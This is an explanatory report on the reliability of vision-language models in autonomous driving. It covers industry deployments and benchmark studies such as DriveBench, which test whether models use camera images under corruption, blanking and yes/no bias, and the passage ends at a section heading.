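# Reliability of vision-language models for autonomous driving: perception, data and metrics

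## How vision-language models are used in driving, and what reliability means

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. Developers train general-purpose VLMs on very large collections of images and text so that the models can describe a photograph, read a sign in it or answer a question about it. Driving researchers began adapting language models, and then VLMs, to road scenes around 2023. As of late 2026, several companies say that such models run in their vehicles or help train the software that does. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM extended to output a driving path or control commands as well as text.

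Most earlier self-driving software divides the work among modules: one network detects objects, another predicts where they will move, and a planner chooses a path. End-to-end systems instead use a single network that learns to turn sensor data into a path, mostly by imitating recorded drives. VLMs add knowledge from outside driving and can put their decisions into words. But a VLM can also produce a fluent, sensible reply about a street without using the picture of it, because advice like "slow down and watch for pedestrians" suits so many streets. Reliability therefore depends on whether a model bases its driving decisions on what the cameras show, and on whether the usual tests would reveal it if it did not.

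### From camera frame to path

Suppose a car approaches a junction at 30 km/h. The traffic light is green, but two cars have collided, and a police officer stands in the lane with a raised palm. Six cameras record the scene.

An image encoder cuts each frame into small square patches and converts every patch into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises its content. A smaller network converts those vectors into visual tokens, which have the format the language model uses for words. A frame of 448 by 448 pixels with patches of 14 by 14 pixels gives a grid of 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches. If the model merges each block of four patches into one token, six cameras yield 1,536 tokens for a single instant and 6,144 for four successive instants. Every token takes computing time, so designers have reason to keep frames small, but smaller frames show less detail. In a 448-pixel frame that spans 60 degrees,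 an officer 1.8 metres tall and 40 metres away is about 17 pixels high, little more than one patch, and the officer's raised hand covers about two pixels.

The model receives these tokens along with text that gives the question or instruction, a route command such as "go straight", and the ego status, which is the speed, acceleration and recent path of the car being controlled (the ego vehicle). Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* shows this arrangement for EMMA, a research model from the robotaxi company Waymo. EMMA takes camera images, a high-level command and past ego status as input and outputs future waypoints.

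The language model processes the whole sequence together and generates its output one token at a time. Write $v$ for the visual tokens, $q$ for the question and $e$ for the ego status. For each possible answer $y$ the model computes a probability

$$p(y \mid v, q, e).$$

This expression allows the output to depend only slightly on $v$. Training rewards answers that match the recorded ones, so when $q$ and $e$ are enough to predict those answers, a model can do well in training while making little use of the image.

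The model may output a sentence ("Stop, an officer is directing traffic") or the path itself in text form, as a list of coordinates for the next few seconds, as in EMMA. A separate component may instead produce the path, as in NVIDIA's open Alpamayo models. According to NVIDIA, Alpamayo 1 joins a vision-and-language backbone of 8.2 billion parameters to an "action expert" of 2.3 billion, which produces the path. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) presents the newer Alpamayo 2 Edge, whose action expert is a diffusion model, a network that starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a path. Because text and path come from different parts of such a system, an engineer has to test whether they agree.

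### Answering, advising and planning

In question answering, a model replies to a person or another program and does not control the car. In Vanhoucke's example, someone asks whether they can park in a certain spot at 4 pm on a Wednesday, and the VLM replies that they can, for up to an hour. An error there would result in a fine. Errors have wider effects when developers use the answers to label training data or to grade other driving software, both of which NVIDIA (2026) lists among the uses of Alpamayo 1. A wrong label then affects the next model trained on that data, possibly without anyone noticing.

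A vision-language model (VLM) can run beside a faster driving system and inform its decisions. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes such a design. A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data for quick reactions, while a "Driving VLM", trained using Google's Gemini, interprets the meaning of camera images. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is on fire and the lanes past it may be physically clear, but the VLM can contribute a signal that prompts the car to turn around or take another route.

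If the VLM misses the fire, the car has only the geometry to rely on, which shows an open lane. A false alarm causes a needless detour or a stop in traffic. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a separate validation layer also checks every proposed path against physical constraints and traffic law, but a path past a burning car could satisfy both. Waymo mentions that the layer also borrows reasoning techniques from generative AI. These might help, but it is not clear that the layer covers the cases the VLM is meant to handle.

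In direct planning, a VLA produces the path that the car follows. If it misreads a hand signal, the car can act on the mistake within a fraction of a second. The remaining protections are any checks between the model and the brakes, and a human driver, if one is watching. Responding too late is also a failure. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), NVIDIA researchers' survey of 171 papers, lists a response time of 4.46 seconds for a research planner called OneVL and 6.58 seconds for a comparison model that wrote out its reasoning in words. A car at 50 km/h would travel 62 metres before OneVL responded and 91 metres before the comparison model did.

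Waymo keeps the VLM in an advisory role because it judges VLMs too slow for real-time control and, on their own, too weak in spatial awareness. NVIDIA is trying to solve the speed problem with a smaller model. Alpamayo 2 Edge has a backbone of 2 billion parameters and generates written reasoning only when a situation calls for it. A machine-written summary attached to NVIDIA's post says the model takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to go from camera image to planned path on the company's vehicle computer. A car at 50 km/h travels about two and a half metres in that time. The latency figure needs confirmation from a better source.

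### The case that developers make

The main argument for using vision-language models in driving is that they may help with rare situations. Any one of these, such as a burning van or an officer overruling a green light, hardly ever occurs, but there are so many kinds that a car will keep meeting some of them. Engineers call this the long tail. A system that learns only by imitating recorded drives has few examples of each to copy. A model also trained on general text and images may have enough general knowledge to work out what a fire or a raised palm implies. NVIDIA makes this argument for Alpamayo, which it says can work through novel scenarios step by step, and Waymo makes it for its Driving VLM, which draws on Gemini's world knowledge.

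The other argument for using these models is that they could explain their decisions, whereas an ordinary end-to-end network outputs only a path. NVIDIA promises "human-readable reasoning traces" that show why a vehicle made a decision. These would help an engineer find a fault and might help a passenger or a regulator trust the result.

A model's general knowledge helps with a rare scene only if the model applies it to the scene in front of the car, but the model can also use that knowledge to give a plausible answer without using the image at all. The model's explanation of a decision helps engineers only if it describes what actually produced that decision. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models "still hallucinate", or produce statements with no basis in their input.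 His claim holds regardless of Waymo's commercial interest in it, which arises because he was arguing against rivals that rely on a single end-to-end system.

According to the abstract of a talk by Xianming Liu, NYU's *XPENG VLA2.0* (2025), the Chinese carmaker XPENG's VLA 2.0 bypasses "language bottlenecks" to turn visual data directly into action. One argument for this is that, as Tang and colleagues observe, a rubbish bin and a stalled car are far apart in language but identical as things to steer around. But a system that produces no words cannot offer the benefit of explained decisions, so the label "VLA" does not guarantee that a car can provide explanations in text.

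### Vehicle programmes in late 2026

At level 2 automation, the driver must watch the road constantly and remains responsible. At level 4, the system drives within a defined area and under set conditions, and nobody has to be ready to take over. Nearly everything known about how VLMs are used at either level comes from the companies themselves or from press reports of their announcements.

Waymo runs a level 4 service and reports more than 200 million fully autonomous miles. Its VLM has an advisory role, supplying what Waymo calls semantic "hints". The full-size models are too large for a car, so Waymo distils them, training smaller models to reproduce their behaviour, and says that the onboard software mirrors the structure of the large model. Waymo's conference slides show that the hints can be numerical vectors, called "VLM embeddings", as well as text and rationales. Neither of Waymo's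 two posts gives a figure for how often the VLM's signals change the car's path, or how often they are wrong. The company's mileage is evidence about the whole system, including its lidar, radar, maps and validation layer, but is very weak evidence about the VLM alone.

XPENG sells cars in which a VLA does the planning. Gasgoo's *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup* (2026) dates the full rollout of the second-generation system to 22 September. XPENG (2026) had announced with its second-quarter results that the new version would combine VLA and VLM models. On 25 November, XPENG (2026) presented a layered architecture in which VLA 2.0 is the fast layer that turns perception into action and a slower layer does vision-language task planning. In this design, a VLM would sit above a planner that works without words, but the release gives no date for when the slow layer will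 reach customers' cars. According to the same release, XPENG's robotaxis are carrying passengers in driverless tests, and the company plans a demonstration service in parts of Guangzhou by the end of 2026.

It is harder to establish whether NVIDIA's Alpamayo runs in cars, because the statements about it conflict. In January 2026 NVIDIA described the models as teachers from which developers would distil smaller ones, "rather than running directly in-vehicle". At about the same time, as Electrek reported, NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang said that the Mercedes-Benz CLA would ship with NVIDIA's full driving software, including Alpamayo's reasoning. An NVIDIA product page now describes the Alpamayo VLA as deployed in the end-to-end half of its DRIVE AV software, alongside a safety-certified half for perception and planning. These accounts may be compatible if the cars run smaller models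 distilled from the large ones. According to Verdict's *Nvidia rolls out 32bn-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super for robotaxis*, the 32-billion-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super is likewise meant to be compressed into smaller in-vehicle models, and Alpamayo 2 Edge is small enough to run in a car. None of these statements identifies the model version in the CLA or how much of the steering it decides.

The Mercedes product is MB.Drive Assist Pro, a level 2 system for city driving. Fakti.bg's *Mercedes launches MB.Drive Assist Pro in Germany* lists the "Alpamayo Stack" among its components. According to dpa-AFX's *Mercedes-Benz Introduces MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO To Make City Driving Easier From 2027* (2026), selected customers in Stuttgart and Munich get it from the end of 2026, and orders open in the first half of 2027. Reports disagree about whether it has launched in the United States. La Rocco, in *MB.Drive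 Assist Pro in Berlin*, wrote in October 2026 that the system had already started in China and North America, but UA.News' *Mercedes-Benz to launch urban driver assistance in 2027* cites a later report from The Verge that early access in California was still a month away. It is safest to treat the system as a level 2 product at the start of its release that, according to NVIDIA, has a VLA somewhere in its software.

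### Four questions about reliability

A driving VLM is reliable if its answers depend on the image and are correct, its confidence falls when it is wrong, and the car's path matches the model's text.

Visual grounding means that a model's answer depends on what the image shows. In the junction scene, if a tester keeps $q$ and $e$ fixed but changes the picture so that the officer waves the car on, a grounded model's answer shifts from "stop" towards "proceed with care". In the cruder blank-image test, the tester blacks out or withholds the picture and compares $p(y \mid v, q, e)$ with $p(y \mid \varnothing, q, e)$. Without the picture, the model can rely only on its language prior, which is the answer it would give from the wording of the question and general knowledge alone, and on any ego status in the prompt. A single match between the two results proves little, since the street may happen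 to be what the prior predicts. If the results still match over thousands of questions whose right answers vary from scene to scene, the most likely explanation is that the model makes little use of the image.

A grounded answer can still be wrong. A model might detect the figure in the road, mistake it for a pedestrian and advise waiting until the lane is clear. Another model might answer "stop" without using the image and be right by luck. The lucky answer is more misleading in a test because it scores full marks in ordinary scenes but fails in unusual ones, where developers most want help. Some of the literature combines grounding and correctness. Tang and colleagues, for example, use "grounding" for the stricter condition that reasoning correctly reflects the scene.

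Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct. Calibration is important when the model gives hints to a faster driving system, because that system can discount a hint with low confidence but has no basis for discounting a false one with high confidence.

The question of whether text and path match applies to any VLA that generates text. Such a model could output "stop for the officer" with a path that runs straight through the junction. Even when the two agree, the text may not have influenced the path. Tang and colleagues therefore define a stronger property, action-faithfulness, which holds only if the action relies on the reasoning. They also explain why a good result on one of the four questions cannot replace results on the others. Question-answering tests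 rarely measure an answer's consequences on the road, planning tests rarely inspect the reasoning, and simulated drives rarely check whether the reasoning had any effect.

### How testers score a path

The commonest score for a planned path is the average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between matching points of two paths. Let $\hat{p}_t$ be the planned position at time step $t$, $p_t$ the position that the recorded car actually reached, and $T$ the number of steps. Then

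$$\mathrm{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat{p}_t - p_t \rVert_2 , \qquad \mathrm{FDE} = \lVert \hat{p}_T - p_T \rVert_2 .$$

The final displacement error (FDE) is the distance between the planned and recorded positions at the last step. If a plan lies 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 metres from the recorded path at four successive steps, its average displacement error (ADE) is 1.25 metres and its FDE is 2.0 metres. When a model proposes several paths, minADE is the lowest ADE among them.

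Many papers report a similar quantity as "average L2". The survey by Tang and colleagues lists an average L2 error of 0.40 metres for the research system DriveVLM alone and 0.31 metres when its developers paired it with a conventional planner. This improvement, from a single study, is modest evidence for the advisory design. The survey does not rank such numbers across papers because their time horizons, inputs and definitions differ.

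DriveVLM's figures come from open-loop testing, which scores a plan against a recorded drive. Waymo compares this to stepping into a video replay, where the surrounding traffic moves but doesn't react to the car. Even if the plan would have put the car on the pavement, the next frame still shows the view from the lane where the original driver stayed. In closed-loop testing, usually done in a simulator, the plan moves the car and so changes the next camera view. Other road users can also react. A drift of 20 centimetres changes the next view, which changes the next plan, so small errors can grow in a way that a replay doesn't show.

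Developers also use closed loops for training. NVIDIA reports that, by its own measurements, such training gave Alpamayo 2 Edge a 48.9% relative improvement in closed-loop driving over the best version without it.

Three datasets recur in this research. nuScenes contains 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long and recorded with six cameras, lidar and radar. BDD100K, from the University of California, Berkeley, contains 100,000 driving videos from the United States. DriveLM adds questions and answers to nuScenes scenes about what is there, what will move, and what the car should do. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) uses DriveBench, a test built from DriveLM, to check whether twelve models base their answers on the camera images, first by degrading the images and then by removing them.

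## What happens when the camera image is degraded or removed

Xie and colleagues built DriveBench from 200 keyframes of DriveLM, each an annotated instant of a recorded drive with a picture from each of the car's six cameras. The benchmark has 1,261 questions about these instants: 400 perception questions about what is around the car and how it is moving, 61 prediction questions about which objects will matter next, 600 planning questions about what the car could safely do, and 200 behaviour questions about the car's steering and speed. All the behaviour questions and half of the perception questions are multiple choice, so a tester can mark each reply right or wrong. Xie and colleagues used another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to score the open answers, and the explanations that models had to give with their choices, out of 100.

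The main results rest on 1,261 of the 20,498 published question-answer pairs. The other 19,237 belong to an additional set that mentions the corruptions or asks about them. The 19,200 published images come from 200 keyframes, each captured by six cameras, with every picture included once clean and once under each of 15 corruptions.

Software produces all fifteen corruptions. Five imitate weather and light (brightness, darkness, snow, fog and rain), and two imitate water or dirt on the lens. Three imitate sensor faults, two imitate blur, and three imitate transmission damage, such as heavy video compression. The fog is a layer of noise blended over the picture, and a lost frame is a black image. In the blank-image test, every picture is black and the wording of the question stays the same.

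The test covered twelve models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, nine general-purpose open models, and two models adapted to driving, DriveLM-Agent and Dolphins. All of them date from 2023 or 2024 and have newer successors, so their scores are out of date. The results still matter because the blank-image test exposed a weakness in how researchers measure driving models, which can remain even as the models change. The main scores are the same in the January 2025 preprint and the version published at the computer vision conference ICCV in October 2025.

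### Fog, noise and lost frames

The judge gave GPT-4o's planning answers 75.75 points with clean images and an average of 75.36 with corrupted ones. The model's accuracy on the multiple-choice perception questions was 59.0% with clean images and averaged 56.7% across the fifteen corrupted conditions listed in Xie and colleagues' supplement.

People did far better than the models on clean images and lost far more accuracy on corrupted ones. They answered 93.3% of the perception questions correctly on clean images and averaged 60.9% across the fifteen corruptions, so the corruptions did hide information that a person would use. The human figures come from small samples, though. Each condition used only 15 of the 200 keyframes, mostly different ones each time, and 93.3% corresponds to 14 right answers out of 15.

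The oddest result came from fog, where people answered 5 of 15 questions correctly, the rate expected from guessing among three options. In the same kind of fog, GPT-4o scored 61.0%, Qwen2-VL-72B 59.5% and Phi-3 55.0%, and eleven of the twelve models scored higher than the people. With only 15 questions, the true human accuracy could be anywhere from about 15% to 58%, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But a 4-billion-parameter model is unlikely to see through fog better than a person does, so many of the models' answers probably came from something other than the image.

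Several models gave their usual answers when the image was degraded, but their answers changed when some frames were blacked out. With those frames missing, Qwen2-VL-72B fell from 60.0% to 29.5% and Phi-3 from 54.5% to 23.5%, while GPT-4o fell only to 51.5%.

### Blank images

When every camera image was black, GPT-4o still scored 73.21 on planning, about 97% of its score with clean images. Its prediction score fell from 51.30 to 49.05. The judge also gives points for clear reasoning and good grammar, which don't depend on the image, so accuracy on the multiple-choice perception questions is stronger evidence. The main paper reports results for seven models, and the supplement covers all twelve.

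| Model | Clean image | Blank image | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% | +0.5 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% | +2.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0% | 56.5% | −2.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.0 |
| Dolphins | 7.0% | 9.0% | +2.0 |
| DriveLM-Agent | 40.0% | 23.0% | −17.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% | −20.5 |
| Oryx | 51.0% | 19.0% | −32.0 |
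| InternVL2 | 56.5% | 23.5% | −33.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0% | 23.5% | −36.5 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% | −37.0 |

Xie and colleagues stress that a large portion of the models show no clear fall in score. This is true of six of the twelve models. The other six lost between 17 and 37 points, and three of these (InternVL2, Oryx and DriveLM-Agent) are missing from the main paper's table.

The models whose scores held steady are also a mixed group. Dolphins got almost everything wrong with or without pictures. Both LLaVA-1.5 models answered "Going ahead" whatever the picture showed. That answer scores exactly 50%, because it is right for half of the questions even after Xie and colleagues rebalanced the set. Only GPT-4o, Phi-3.5 and Qwen2-VL-7B stayed above 50%.

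A program that answers "Going ahead" every time would score 50%. Even with clean images, the best model in the table scored only ten points higher.

### Wrong guesses or refusals

A model that lost 37 points may have guessed badly, or it may have declined to answer because it had no usable image. The difference matters for a driving system, because when a model correctly reports a black image, the car can rely on another sensor or slow down.

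Random guessing among three options yields about 33%, and on 200 questions it would rarely score below 27%. Phi-3, Oryx, DriveLM-Agent, InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL-72B all scored below 27%. A model could score this low by repeatedly choosing a turning option, which is correct less often, or by giving many replies that match none of the options.

Some of the models' replies seem to have matched none of the answer options. In the supplement, Xie and colleagues map the models' answers by object position and note that the maps include only replies that match one of the options. With blank images, Qwen2-VL-72B's judge score on the open prediction questions dropped from 49.35 to 5.57, and Phi-3.5's from 45.13 to 4.92. Fluent but invented answers would normally score higher with this judge. In a separate experiment, where the question named the corruption, some models replied that they could not determine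 how the object was moving.

When the images were black, Qwen2-VL-72B's accuracy on the behaviour questions rose from 23.0% to 36.5%, so it was still choosing options there rather than always refusing. Refusals probably explain part of the fall in accuracy on the perception questions, but Xie and colleagues don't report how many there were, so we can't tell how much they contributed.

This gap matters when ranking models by the test. If accuracy counts a refusal as wrong, a model that always guesses "Going ahead" gets 50% on blank images and scores higher than one that correctly responds that nothing is visible.

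### How a question can give its answer away

DriveBench identifies an object by camera name and coordinates, with (0, 0) at the top left of the image and (1, 1) at the bottom right. One question asks for the moving status of the object in the rear camera at (0.5443, 0.5639), slightly right of and below the centre. An object there is probably a vehicle on the road behind, and a vehicle directly behind is usually following the same lane, so "Going ahead" is a reasonable guess without the image.

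Xie and colleagues print a reply in which the model, given a blank image, reasons from the coordinates that the object is near the centre of the image, is therefore likely to be a vehicle on the road, and is most probably going ahead. They also plot Qwen2-VL-7B's blank-image answers by camera and position to show how the model could be guessing from the text.

To test whether coordinates in the question help the model answer without an image, the researchers replaced them with a red box drawn around the object in the picture. Blanking the image also removes the box, so the model has nothing to indicate the object's location. Qwen2-VL-7B then answered "Going ahead" every time and scored 50.0%, compared with 56.5% when it had coordinates. The result suggests that coordinates help, but the difference is 13 of 200 questions in one model, so it doesn't establish how much they help in general.

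The red-box version also makes the use of the image easier to see. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 56.0% on clean images with boxes, six points above its score with blank images. Under snow, lost frames, zoom blur, bit errors or a reduced colour palette, it scored between 48.5% and 49.5%, losing the entire gain from the image. Coordinates in the question hid this effect, with scores between 54.5% and 60.0% under the same five corruptions. Xie and colleagues interpret the red-box results as largely unchanged by corruption, but a drop of more than six points is large when the image added only six.

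Adding earlier frames had a similar result. When Qwen2-VL-7B also received the two previous keyframes, it scored 61.0% with real images and 51.5% with blank ones, a gap of 9.5 points compared with 2.5 for a single frame. Motion is hard to judge from a still image, so the model's apparent insensitivity to the camera input may come partly from being given only one frame.

### Scores with no room to fall

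GPT-4o scored 25.5% on the behaviour questions with clean images and 24.0% with blank ones. These questions have four options, so Xie and colleagues put random guessing at about 25%. The result is evidence that GPT-4o could not do the task even with clean images. Because its score was already at chance, the lack of a large drop with blank images doesn't show whether it used the clean ones.

Phi-3.5 beat guessing with 36.5% on clean images, but it scored 40.0% with blank ones, so it did not need the pictures to do so. DriveLM-Agent had the highest clean score of the twelve models, 44.0%, and fell to 25.5% with blank images. This result calls for caution because DriveLM-Agent's developers fine-tuned it on DriveLM and the 200 keyframes come from DriveLM's training portion, so the model may have been trained on these scenes. The human baseline is also uncertain, because the main paper gives 69.5%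 while the detailed table in the supplement gives 66.7%, or 10 out of 15. The two also differ on LLaVA-NeXT's clean score, with 33.5% in one and 23.0% in the other.

The choice of questions also affects the comparison. Xie and colleagues removed cases that depend on a faint turn signal, a hidden vehicle or a longer stretch of video. According to the January 2025 version, they also gave priority to cases GPT-4o could interpret correctly. Their reason for removing cases was sensible, since a single picture cannot answer such questions. But many of the removed cases were turning vehicles that GPT-4o had called "Going ahead", so removing them raises the share of questions on which the default guess is right. The selection also favours GPT-4o over the other eleven models, though it cannot have been strict, because GPT-4o still got 41% of the perception questions wrong.

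Equal accuracy is also weaker evidence than it appears. Let $a$ be the share of questions a model gets right only with the image, and $b$ the share it gets right only without it. The difference between the two accuracies is

$$A_{\text{image}} - A_{\text{blank}} = a - b .$$

For GPT-4o this is −0.5 points, or one question in 200. The model may have ignored the image, leaving $a$ and $b$ both close to zero, or the image may have changed many answers, about as often for the worse as for the better. Judging by the totals alone, GPT-4o could have got anywhere from 0 to 81 questions right only with the image. Some of its published mistakes show it using the image badly. For example, it recognised a pedestrian walking towards the left of the frame but answered that the pedestrian was turning left. Comparing the two sets of answers question by question could distinguish between these explanations.

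Xie and colleagues ran a smaller test on BDD-OIA, a dataset that labels road scenes with the actions available to the driver. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of predicted actions that are correct with the share of correct actions that the model predicts. With blank images, Phi-3.5 fell from 29.09 to 15.44, LLaVA-1.5-7B from 27.00 to 17.64 and Qwen2-VL-7B from 20.67 to 15.44. LLaVA-NeXT, whose score was already near the lowest, also ended at 15.44. Phi-3.5 lost nearly half its score on this test but nothing on DriveBench's perception questions, so whether a model appears to rely on camera images depends heavily on the questions.

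The DriveBench results are good evidence that answers produced without camera images can score highly on a driving test, but much weaker evidence of how much any particular model ignores its camera images.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

Later tests also suggest a problem with the questions. In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, tested five models of at most about 10 billion parameters, including NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5. They applied four synthetic corruptions (glare, fog, motion blur and a partly covered lens) to the images in several sets of driving questions.

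One set, DrivingVQA, comes from French driving theory tests. On 1,000 of its questions, no model lost more than 2.2 points under any corruption. Qwen3.5-9B scored 55.8% with clean images and 56.4% with glare, and Alpamayo 1.5 scored 45.5% both with clean images and in fog. This seems to resemble the DriveBench result. Theory questions often depend on traffic rules that a model can know from text, and scores with clean images were not far above guessing.

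The other set, NuScenes-QA-mini, asks the model to count, identify and compare objects. General knowledge helps less with these questions, and the scores changed more.

| Model | Clean | Glare | Fog | Motion blur | Covered lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1% | 29.5% | 40.6% | 41.5% | 40.9% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0% | 29.8% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 36.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5% | 37.2% | 42.3% | 39.8% | 44.7% |
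| Alpamayo 1.5 | 50.0% | 45.1% | 47.4% | 44.2% | 43.6% |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3% | 36.4% | 37.7% | 36.3% | 37.2% |

With 1,117 questions, the margin of error on each figure is about three points, so the effects of glare on the first four models are too large to be chance. Glare may have done the most damage because the synthetic version turns a patch of the image pure white, removing any object inside it, while blur leaves a smeared version behind. Mammen and colleagues conclude that these models still make some use of a corrupted image. The score of DriveFusionQA-4B, which its developers fine-tuned for driving questions, rose slightly under every corruption, which should not happen if the model relied on the image. This comparison of clean and corrupted images does not show how many of the remaining correct answers the models would still give with no image.

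In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) asked six open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, including Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, yes-or-no questions about driving decisions, such as whether to turn on the headlights. The right answer varies between similar scenes. They included blank images in the tests and report that the models made confident decisions even without visual input.

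The prompt accounts for some of that confidence. It allows only "Yes" or "No", so a model that follows it cannot say that the image is black. Gangisetty and colleagues exclude replies that fit neither word from the scoring, so a refusal counts as neither an error nor a correct answer.

With images, LLaVA-OneVision answered 78.3% of the bad-weather questions correctly. SmolVLM scored 66.7%, but it was right on 85.8% of the questions whose answer was "no" and only 43.8% of those whose answer was "yes". These figures imply that about 45% of the answers are "yes", so a program that always answers "no" would score roughly 55%. LLaVA-OneVision scored more than 20 points above that baseline, a much wider margin than any model achieved on DriveBench's perception questions. Some of the margin may come from the wording of individual questions and the rest from the image. Moondream, the smallest model,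 was only about five points above the baseline. It leaned towards "yes", scoring 80.2% on night scenes and 36.6% on clear daytime ones, where most warnings are inappropriate.

The DriveBench pattern therefore holds in part. Small recent models can still give driving answers without an image. A degraded image hardly affects their scores on some question sets, but most of them lose accuracy on questions about particular objects. None of these results covers the largest current models or the versions that carmakers install.

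### Synthetic and real bad weather

Most of this evidence comes from camera images with weather added by software. The scene stays the same, so any change in the model's answer comes from the change in the image. However, the added weather can differ a good deal from real weather.

Fog is the easiest case to work through. Mammen and colleagues replace each pixel value $I$ with

$$I' = (1-\alpha)\,I + 255\,\alpha M ,$$

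where $M$ is a smooth noise pattern and the opacity $\alpha$ is a single number between 0.4 and 0.8 for the whole picture. In real fog the loss of contrast depends on distance. The standard physical model is

$$I' = I e^{-\beta d} + A\,(1-e^{-\beta d}),$$

where $d$ is the distance to the object, $\beta$ the density of the fog and $A$ its brightness. In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, $\beta$ is about 0.03 per metre. A car 10 metres away keeps 74% of its contrast, one at 50 metres keeps 22%, and one at 100 metres keeps 5%. With an opacity of 0.6, the synthetic version leaves every car with 40%. It makes nearby objects too hard to see and distant ones too easy, and distant objects are the ones a driver in fog is most likely to miss.

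Real weather also changes the scene and the right decision. A wet road reflects headlights, snow covers lane markings, and other drivers slow down. DriveBench's main test keeps the answers from the original recording, so a model that recommends slowing down because of the added fog can lose marks for it.

Gangisetty and colleagues tested models on BDD100K photographs taken in real weather. The three strongest models all scored 8 to 9 points lower in rain than on clear days. In fog, InternVL3 scored 16 points lower, but LLaVA-OneVision only 2. All three did better at night than on clear days, but some questions, such as the one about headlights, are easier at night. The samples are also small, with 26 rainy scenes and 16 foggy ones, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference in rain comes from the weather and how much from the scenes and questions.

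They also added synthetic fog, rain and snow to the 24 clear scenes, basing the fog and rain on physical models, and found that the six vision-language models' answers changed little. This is a useful complement to DriveBench because the weather here should affect many of the answers. For example, it is a failure if a model gives the same advice about speed after fog is added to a clear road.

Mammen and colleagues describe three further benchmarks that extend the range of conditions. USB applies 20 synthetic perturbations to unstructured driving scenes. AWDB uses video of real winter driving. ObsDriveBench combines camera, lidar and radar data from real fog, rain, snow and low light, so it can be used to test whether lidar and radar can compensate for a poor camera image.

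## Errors the models make with a clear image

Vision-language models also make mistakes when the camera image is sharp and complete. They often assume that a car is driving forwards, misjudge distances, miss changes in speed and overlook the word "not" in a question. A bias towards answering "yes", or towards answering "no", can hide or exaggerate these errors. Gangisetty and colleagues measured this bias in the same diagnostic study where they tested blank images and images with added weather.

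### Leaning towards yes or no

The study uses 520 images and 26,788 yes-or-no questions. Of the images, 108 are BDD100K photographs that cover different weather and light, 140 are BDD100K photographs of junctions, and 72 are clear scenes with added fog, rain or snow. The other 200 are front-camera frames from nuScenes. A program derived the answers from labels already in the datasets. Some answers come from a single label, such as the colour of a traffic light. Others come from a rule that combines several labels. A rule for whether a driver should slow down, for example, is more open to dispute than the colour of a light. The number of questions overstates the amount of evidence, because there are about 52 for each image.

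The affirmation gap is a model's accuracy when the right answer is "yes" minus its accuracy when the right answer is "no":

$$G = A_{\text{yes}} - A_{\text{no}} .$$

A model that says "yes" too readily is right more often on "yes" cases than on "no" cases, which gives it a positive gap. PaliGemma and SmolVLM both scored 66.7% overall on the weather questions. PaliGemma was right on 67.8% of the "yes" cases and 65.8% of the "no" cases, a gap of +2.0 points, while SmolVLM was right on 43.8% and 85.8%, a gap of −42.0. If the question is whether to slow down, a model like SmolVLM will often fail to slow the car when it should, while one like Moondream, with a gap of +29.5, will often slow it unnecessarily.

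| Model | Weather | Junctions | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moondream (2B) | +29.5 | +39.5 | +78.1 |
| PaliGemma (3B) | +2.0 | +3.4 | −23.2 |
| SmolVLM (2.2B) | −42.0 | −3.2 | −42.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision (8B) | −7.0 | +3.4 | −12.5 |
| InternVL3 (8B) | +18.4 | −2.5 | −6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | −6.2 | −2.5 | −36.7 |

SmolVLM's leaning almost disappears at junctions, so the gap depends on the questions as well as the model. The gap matters most on the nuScenes questions, which cover the positions of other road users, what they will do next and what the car should do. Judging by the scores, only about a quarter of the right answers to these questions are "yes". A program that always answered "no" would therefore get about 75%, and only Qwen2.5-VL, with 78.8%, did better. Averaging the "yes" and "no" accuracies removes the advantage of favouring "no", and puts Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 level at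 about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The study's other measure, scene-change sensitivity, is the share of answers that change when software adds weather to a clear scene. The mean over the six models was 29.2%, ranging from 13.4% for Moondream to 39.3% for PaliGemma. Gangisetty and colleagues treat a higher value as a sign of better grounding, but some answers, such as whether the road has a junction, should stay the same when fog is added. If a share $k$ of the answers should change, a perfect model scores $k$, while a model that flips a coin for each answer averages 50%.

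PaliGemma changed its answers most often when fog was added, yet its accuracy on the weather questions was 12 points below LLaVA-OneVision's. Moondream changed few answers because it already recommended too many precautions on clear roads, so few of its answers needed to change for fog. A more useful measure would count only changes from a right answer for the clear scene to a right answer for the foggy one.

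### Direction of travel

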